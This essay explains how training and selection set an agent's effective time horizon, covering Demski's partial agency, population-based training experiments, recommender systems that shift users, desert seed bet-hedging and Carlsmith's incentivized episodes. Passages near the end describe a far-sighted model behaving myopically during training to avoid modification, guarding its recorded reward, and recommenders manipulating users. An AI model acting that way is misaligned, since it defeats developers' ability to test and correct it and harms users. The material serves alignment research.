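In the running example, suppose a noise-free outer process selects the discount factor γ for agents that live 50 steps. Early in life, each agent can give up 1 unit to gain 3 units 20 steps later. An agent accepts if its γ is above about 0.947, so the outer process rejects every lower value. Agents with γ values of 0.95 and 0.999 make the same choices, so the process does not favor either value.

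If the agents can also give up 1 unit for 3 units a hundred steps later, those with γ above 0.989 accept but die before the 3 units arrive. The outer process then selects against those values of γ too, which shortens the agents' horizon.

| Trades available in a 50-step life | Discount factors with the best score | Would the agent accept the 100-step trade in a longer life? |
|---|---|---|
| 20-step trade only | above 0.947 | Yes, if γ happens to be above 0.989 |
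| 20-step and 100-step trades | between 0.947 and 0.989 | No |

A short outer horizon therefore shortens the inner one only when looking further ahead lowers the score. Otherwise, the inner horizon may be long or short by accident. In practice, looking further ahead usually has some drawback, because a higher discount factor makes returns noisier and a larger brain uses more energy.

The agents that practised on empty boxes had the opposite combination, a long outer horizon and a short inner one. Their evolved rewards made up for the short inner horizon, but would not have helped them with a sacrifice that was new to their world.

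## Effects that outlast the episode or the lifetime

When an episode ends at step 50, the 3 units due at step 100 may still go to the same network in its next episode, or to an animal's descendants after its death. Suppose that giving up 1 unit in one episode adds 3 units to the next. A network that always gives up the unit then scores 2 more per episode than one that never does, but ordinary training can still teach it to keep the unit.

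### Why the next example brings no credit

Let *p* be the probability that the network gives up the unit in the current episode, and *q* the probability that it did so in the previous one. The expected score is 3*q* − *p*. The network hardly changes between two episodes, so *p* and *q* are nearly equal, and increasing both together would raise the expected score with a slope of 2. But a training program that treats episodes as separate holds *q* fixed, so it computes a slope of −1 and trains the network to give up the unit less often, which lowers the scores of all later episodes.

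Demski's *Partial Agency* describes this as a gradient that passes through one channel of influence and stops at another. His main example is a network that learns from labelled examples and could affect which examples come next. Suppose one part of the network makes the answer to the first example slightly worse, but in a way that makes the second example much easier. Training then reinforces the parts that produced the good second answer, but it only penalizes the part that made the second example easier, because of its effect on the first answer.

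That part can still receive credit if it also helps to answer the second example. Demski calls this situation fragile because other parts of the network may also be able to give the easy answer. He compares them to parasites, which benefit from the manipulation without contributing to it. If *k* parts share a credit of 3 equally, the part that made the sacrifice ends up with 3/*k* − 1, which is negative when *k* is greater than 3.

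Demski considers this good in a system that makes predictions, since its predictions should change to fit the world and not the other way round. He expects similar limits in most learning, because a learner has to meet similar situations repeatedly and discounting acts almost like an episode boundary. But he doesn't claim that every learning algorithm produces agents with such limits.

### Shah and Hubinger on the argument

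Shah, commenting on the essay, traced the effect to the way learning algorithms handle data. An ideal learner could run all of history from outside the world, score the result, improve the agent and run history again, so it would count every consequence. A real learner has to divide experience into data points, such as a question with its answer, an episode or one play of a game. It treats these as independent samples, so it can't represent an influence that runs from one to the next.

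Demski first liked this account but later decided that independence was irrelevant. His counterexample is Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that shifts weight among all computable hypotheses towards those that predict best. It doesn't assume that observations are independent, yet it scores each hypothesis only on its predictions, regardless of how much that hypothesis affected the data.

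Suppose the leading hypothesis makes a bad prediction in every round because this makes the next observation easy to predict. A rival hypothesis predicts as well as it can the first time and also scores well on the easy observation. If each bad prediction halves the leader's weight relative to the rival's, a thousandfold lead disappears after ten rounds. The leader then has too little weight to influence the data, and the manipulation stops. Shah replied that he had offered independence only as a particularly clean case. Demski's explanation covers more cases, because parasites can spread wherever the score doesn't depend on what caused the benefit.

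The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger raised a different objection: a far-sighted agent can act myopically during training. If an agent has a goal years ahead and expects its developers to modify it when its score drops, it will refuse the trade in every training episode. Training then puts no more pressure on it to change than on an agent that cares only about the current episode. Hubinger also thought that far-sighted agents might be simpler than agents with limited time horizons, so training might find them more easily.

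Demski replied to Hubinger's point about simplicity that if training discourages manipulation, manipulators will eventually lose, though their simplicity might make them common for a while. He accepted Hubinger's other points. His argument therefore helps predict what a network does in training, but is much less useful for predicting what it would do if it later saw a safe opportunity to manipulate.

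### A claim about evolution, and its retraction

A commenter on *Partial Agency* claimed in 2019 that an evolutionary algorithm might be more likely to reward a sacrifice that brings a later benefit, because it scores whole networks. The commenter worked out an example in a comment on a later essay by Demski.

In the example, models predict random labels in the first round, so none can do better than chance. But if one parameter is large, the model's first-round predictions make the labels in the second round easier to predict. The parameter has no effect on the model's predictions in the second round. Gradient descent would not increase it, because the slope of the loss with respect to it is zero in both rounds. The commenter thought an evolutionary algorithm would increase it, since models with the large value would do better in the second round.

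Demski asked why they would. He pictured a population of models that all predict the same stream of labels, and a system that outputs an average of their predictions. If many models have the large value, the second round becomes easier for every model, including those without it, so models with the large value gain no advantage and don't become more common. The commenter agreed, called the example confused and withdrew the general argument, which they had wrongly extended from a theoretical training algorithm to evolutionary algorithms in general.

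Demski's reply depends on all the models sharing one environment. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a population gives up 1 unit per round, and that each sacrifice produces 3 units in the next round. A share *r* of those 3 units goes to the lineage that made the sacrifice, and the rest spreads evenly over the population. The scores per round are then:

with the sacrifice: 3*r* + 3(1 − *r*)*f* − 1

without it: 3(1 − *r*)*f*

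The difference is 3*r* − 1. If the population shares everything, *r* is 0, and those that make the sacrifice are 1 unit behind. They disappear, although the whole population would be better off if everyone made it. If each lineage keeps its own environment, *r* is 1, and those that make the sacrifice are 2 units ahead. The two groups do equally well when *r* is one third. Parental care can evolve for a similar reason, since most of its benefit goes to young that carry the parent's genes.

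So the withdrawn claim is correct for populations whose members keep separate environments. A single network trained by gradient descent already has its own environment, but the slope it follows is still −1 because the update compares actions within an episode rather than whole lineages.

Demski points out that a gene can spread by lowering the reproduction of other organisms, as well as by raising that of its carriers. In principle, a population could evolve to extinction this way. He thinks the effect is usually small, because a gene can rarely do much harm to organisms that don't carry it, and those organisms tend to evolve countermeasures.

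### A game against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested both kinds of training in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They were concerned about systems such as news recommenders, which should predict what users will click but could also raise their accuracy by changing the users. A myopic system, which optimizes only its next prediction, has no incentive to do this. They wanted to know whether such a system stays myopic when the training method changes.

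In the simplest test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, "cooperate" and "defect". Its reward depends on its current action and its previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | +0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained agents by REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, so each action got credit only for its immediate reward. They therefore intended the agents to learn to defect.

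The agent had one adjustable parameter, which set its probability of defecting, and couldn't see its previous action. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost never learned to cooperate. The extra 1 unit of reward from an earlier cooperation doesn't change this, because in REINFORCE the credit an action gets for reward it didn't cause cancels out on average.

The researchers then added population-based training, an outer process that DeepMind also used for its capture-the-flag agents. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, a program replaces the worst 20% of the learners with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Here the program ranked learners by their reward on the last step of the interval. The inner training still used a discount factor of 0.

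With populations of up to 1,000 learners and short intervals, agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner played against its own past, so those that cooperated kept the benefit. Larger populations were more likely to contain a few strong cooperators for the program to copy, and shorter intervals gave it more chances to copy them.

Cooperation appeared even with an interval of one step, which seems too short for the ranking to reward it. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example in which five learners all cooperate and score 0. One switches to defecting and scores 0.5, so the program copies it over another learner. In the next step, the first defector scores −0.5 because it defected in the previous step, while its copy scores 0.5. They describe what follows as a repeating cycle. If we apply the same rules for a few more steps, both defectors score −0.5, the program replaces them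 one after the other, and everyone cooperates again.

With one-step intervals, the same rules make cooperation harder to start than to preserve. A lone cooperator among defectors scores −1 in its first step, so the program replaces it before it can benefit.

### Moving learners between environments

To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners through different copies of the environment. Each learner acted once in a copy before moving on, so the reward for its cooperation went to the next learner to arrive there. In the formula above, *r* fell from 1 to about 0. Cooperation dropped to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

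They also replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE process that maximised the total reward over an interval. Agents then learned to cooperate only if the interval was longer than one step. Population-based training therefore seems to encourage cooperation for two separate reasons. It scores learners over a longer horizon, and a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it tends to receive a higher reward.

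The correlation can mislead a learner without any outer process. Krueger and colleagues trained 30 agents by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, and 10 of them learned to cooperate around 80 to 90% of the time. Q-learning here averaged all the past rewards for each action. An agent that usually cooperates mostly earns 0 for cooperating. If it switches to defecting for a while, its first defection earns 0.5, but the following ones earn −0.5, which lowers the average for defecting until the agent goes back to cooperating. In the agents that cooperated, both averages stayed near −0.07.

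The researchers started each agent in a cooperative state and gave it an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that start, every agent learned to defect. The result shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it isn't evidence that Q-learning often fails in this way.

The researchers also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training with 20 recommenders raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the users faster. Among recommenders more than 60% accurate, it changed users more for the same accuracy. Moving the recommenders between environments didn't help here. The researchers suggest that the simulated audiences had grown so different that the best recommendations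 for one no longer suited another.

This evidence comes from tiny networks in environments designed to contain the incentive. It shows that an outer process can reward a sacrifice in one episode for gains in later ones, even when the inner process gives no credit for those gains. It doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a large commercial system.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adds a mathematical argument about more realistic recommenders. Many of these choose items one at a time, but judge each by its predicted effect on a long-term measure, such as how much a user will watch over the coming weeks. Engineers later retrain the recommender on the data it has produced. Each round of retraining estimates what follows each choice under the old policy and then picks the best choice, which is a standard way to improve a policy in reinforcement learning.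 In the running example, an item that loses 1 unit now and gains 3 a hundred steps later has a predicted value of +2, so the recommender shows it.

Repeated retraining therefore brings such a system close to full reinforcement learning, with a horizon as long as the longest measure it optimises. The paper acknowledges that its model simplifies how companies train and deploy recommenders. Unlike the mechanism in Krueger and colleagues' experiment, this one needs no population or private environment, because the recommender's score already includes the later benefit.

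### Seeds that wait

Desert plants that live for less than a year make sacrifices that pay off only after their death. Some of their seeds stay dormant in the soil through a rainy season in which they could have grown. The biologist Dan Cohen analysed this choice mathematically in 1966. If a fraction *g* of seeds germinates, the number of seeds changes each year by the factor

growth = (1 − *g*)·*s* + *g*·*Y*

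Here *s* is the chance that a dormant seed survives the year, and *Y* is the number of new seeds a germinating seed produces, which depends on the rain.

The yearly growth factors multiply, as they did for the animals whose offspring varied between good and bad years. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the type with the highest average logarithm of growth outgrows the others in the long run. Suppose good and bad years are equally common, *Y* is 5 in good years and 0 in bad ones, and 80% of dormant seeds survive each year.

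| Seeds that germinate | Growth in a good year | Growth in a bad year | Average growth | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 2.48 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 1.09 |
| 70% | 3.74 | 0.24 | 1.99 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 5.00 | 0 | 2.50 | 0 |

Plants whose seeds all germinate have the highest average growth but die out in the first bad year. After ten good and ten bad years, 100 seeds become about 570 if 40% germinate each year, but only 34 if 70% do. Holding back some seeds is an example of what biologists call bet-hedging. *Bet hedging in desert winter annual plants* (Gremer and Venable, 2013) defines it as sacrificing average fitness to reduce its variance.

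Field data from Arizona fit Cohen's model. According to the Desert Laboratory's *Bet hedging seed banks*, 21 years of records show that reproduction varies with rainfall, more in some species than in others. The species with more variable reproduction germinate a smaller fraction of their seeds.

Dormancy may also let a seed that responds to temperature or moisture wait for a season in which it is likely to do well. Gremer, Kimball and Venable's *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals* examines both this explanation and bet-hedging in 12 species. A low germination rate is better evidence of bet-hedging when seeds stay dormant even in conditions that predict a good year.

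Selection can favor this sacrifice because the dormant seeds carry the genes that made them dormant. The plant is dead when the drought comes, but its own lineage benefits, as in the formula when *r* is 1. Future droughts have no effect on selection. Over three good years in a row, the type whose seeds all germinate becomes about eight times as common relative to the 40% type, and only the next drought reverses this. If droughts stopped for long enough, the plants would lose their dormancy and have no protection when droughts returned.

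### Can noise make selection far-sighted?

The 2026 essay *Fruit of Preterition* argues that random noise can make natural selection "hyperopic", the opposite of myopic. As a rule of thumb, selection can act on a difference in fitness *s* only if *s* times the population size is at least 1. In a small population, a trait that slightly reduces fitness at first could therefore survive until its benefit arrives.

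The essay illustrates the long-run advantage of caution with two places to live. In the Gardens, a tribe multiplies tenfold in 99% of generations and dies out in the other 1%. On the Heath, a tribe grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. The Gardens have the higher average growth factor, 9.9 against 1.1, but every tribe that stays there eventually dies out.

However, noise can't protect the Heath-dwellers if the two types compete for the same space. Suppose they start with equal numbers in a population that food limits to a million. The Garden type grows about nine times as fast, so fewer than one Heath-dweller is left after seven generations. The chance of a disaster in the Gardens during that time is about 7%, so the Garden type usually takes over, and the first disaster then kills everyone. The cautious Heath-dwellers can win only if they live apart from the Garden type, just as separate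 environments protected the cooperators in population-based training.

A second model in the essay is more favourable to its claim. A mutation reduces its carriers' fitness by *s* but prevents a larger loss, *δ*, when the environment changes. The essay concludes that such a mutation can spread if the population size lies between 1/*δ* and 1/*s*, because selection is then strong enough to favour the benefit but too weak to act against the harm. With *s* at 0.0001 and *δ* at 0.01, the range is 100 to 10,000 individuals.

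Within that range, noise stops selection from removing the mutation but doesn't help it spread. In a population of 1,000, a single new mutation with no detectable effect has about a one in a thousand chance of spreading to the whole population. Most such mutations disappear within a few generations, often before the environment changes.

The mutation can also spread without noise. Suppose the environment changes every 50 generations, in a population so large that luck plays no role. Carriers lose about 0.5% relative to the rest between changes and gain 1% at each change, so the mutation spreads. The dormant seeds succeed in the same way. In a small population, noise can preserve a trait with an immediate disadvantage for longer, which makes the search less greedy, but traits with delayed benefits spread because growth compounds over many generations.

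The essay calls this derivation very heuristic. It also says that spectacular cases of long-term selection overriding individual interests seem uncommon in biology, and presents bet-hedging as the cleanest real example.

Its account of cooperation fits the condition on *r* better. Organisms live in isolated patches. Defectors do well within each patch, but patches of cooperators do better overall. If a patch can exclude outsiders and suppress defectors inside, more of the benefit stays with the organisms that produced it. Eventually the patch may reproduce as a unit, much as the cells of a body do. The essay presents this sequence as plausible but not necessary.

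### The period that training rewards

Krueger and colleagues' agents show that what a programmer calls an episode may not match the period over which training rewards consequences. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the two in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). An "intuitive episode" is any natural unit the designers choose, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the period after an action over which training directly pressures the model to take consequences into account. Its length depends on how long outcomes are scored and how far back credit for them reaches.

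If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because no update can depend on anything that happens later. It may be much shorter than six months, but it may also be longer than the intuitive episode, as when population-based training rewards cooperation across steps. Carlsmith thinks such outer processes may often exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. He recommends examining the details of each training process and running experiments.

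People can accidentally extend the incentivized episode. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a developer who later edits the rewards for earlier episodes. A model that cares about its recorded reward then has a reason to protect the record long after the episode ends.

A model may come to care about outcomes beyond the episode it is trained on. Suppose a developer trains a model to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes. The model might learn to want coins within the ten minutes, or coins over all time. If it never has to choose between coins now and coins later, both goals earn the same reward and training doesn't distinguish between them. Carlsmith compares this with people who try to benefit the world a trillion years from now. Evolution has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected for effects that far in the future.

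Carlsmith gives reasons for and against expecting such long-term goals. Goals don't usually come with a time limit. A model that wants to solve a mathematics problem in five minutes may still want a solution afterwards, and making it indifferent to what happens later might take extra training. But training penalises the long-term goal whenever it lowers the current score. If the model spends its five minutes writing a letter urging future mathematicians to work on the problem, it gets no reward.

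It may also be hard for gradient descent to turn a short-term goal into a long-term one through small steps that each improve the score. Carlsmith doubts that a tiny change to a person's brain could turn someone who mainly wants to spend time with their family into someone devoted to the distant future. But he doesn't rule out that gradient descent could make such a change gradually, because networks have so many parameters that intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable.

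Developers could test for long-term goals by letting the model give up 1 coin in this episode for 3 coins after it ends, and train against accepting the trade. Carlsmith thinks this can work while the model doesn't yet understand that it is in training. Once it understands this, a model that wants coins over all time may refuse the trade to avoid being modified, as in Hubinger's objection, so its refusal no longer shows that its planning horizon is short.
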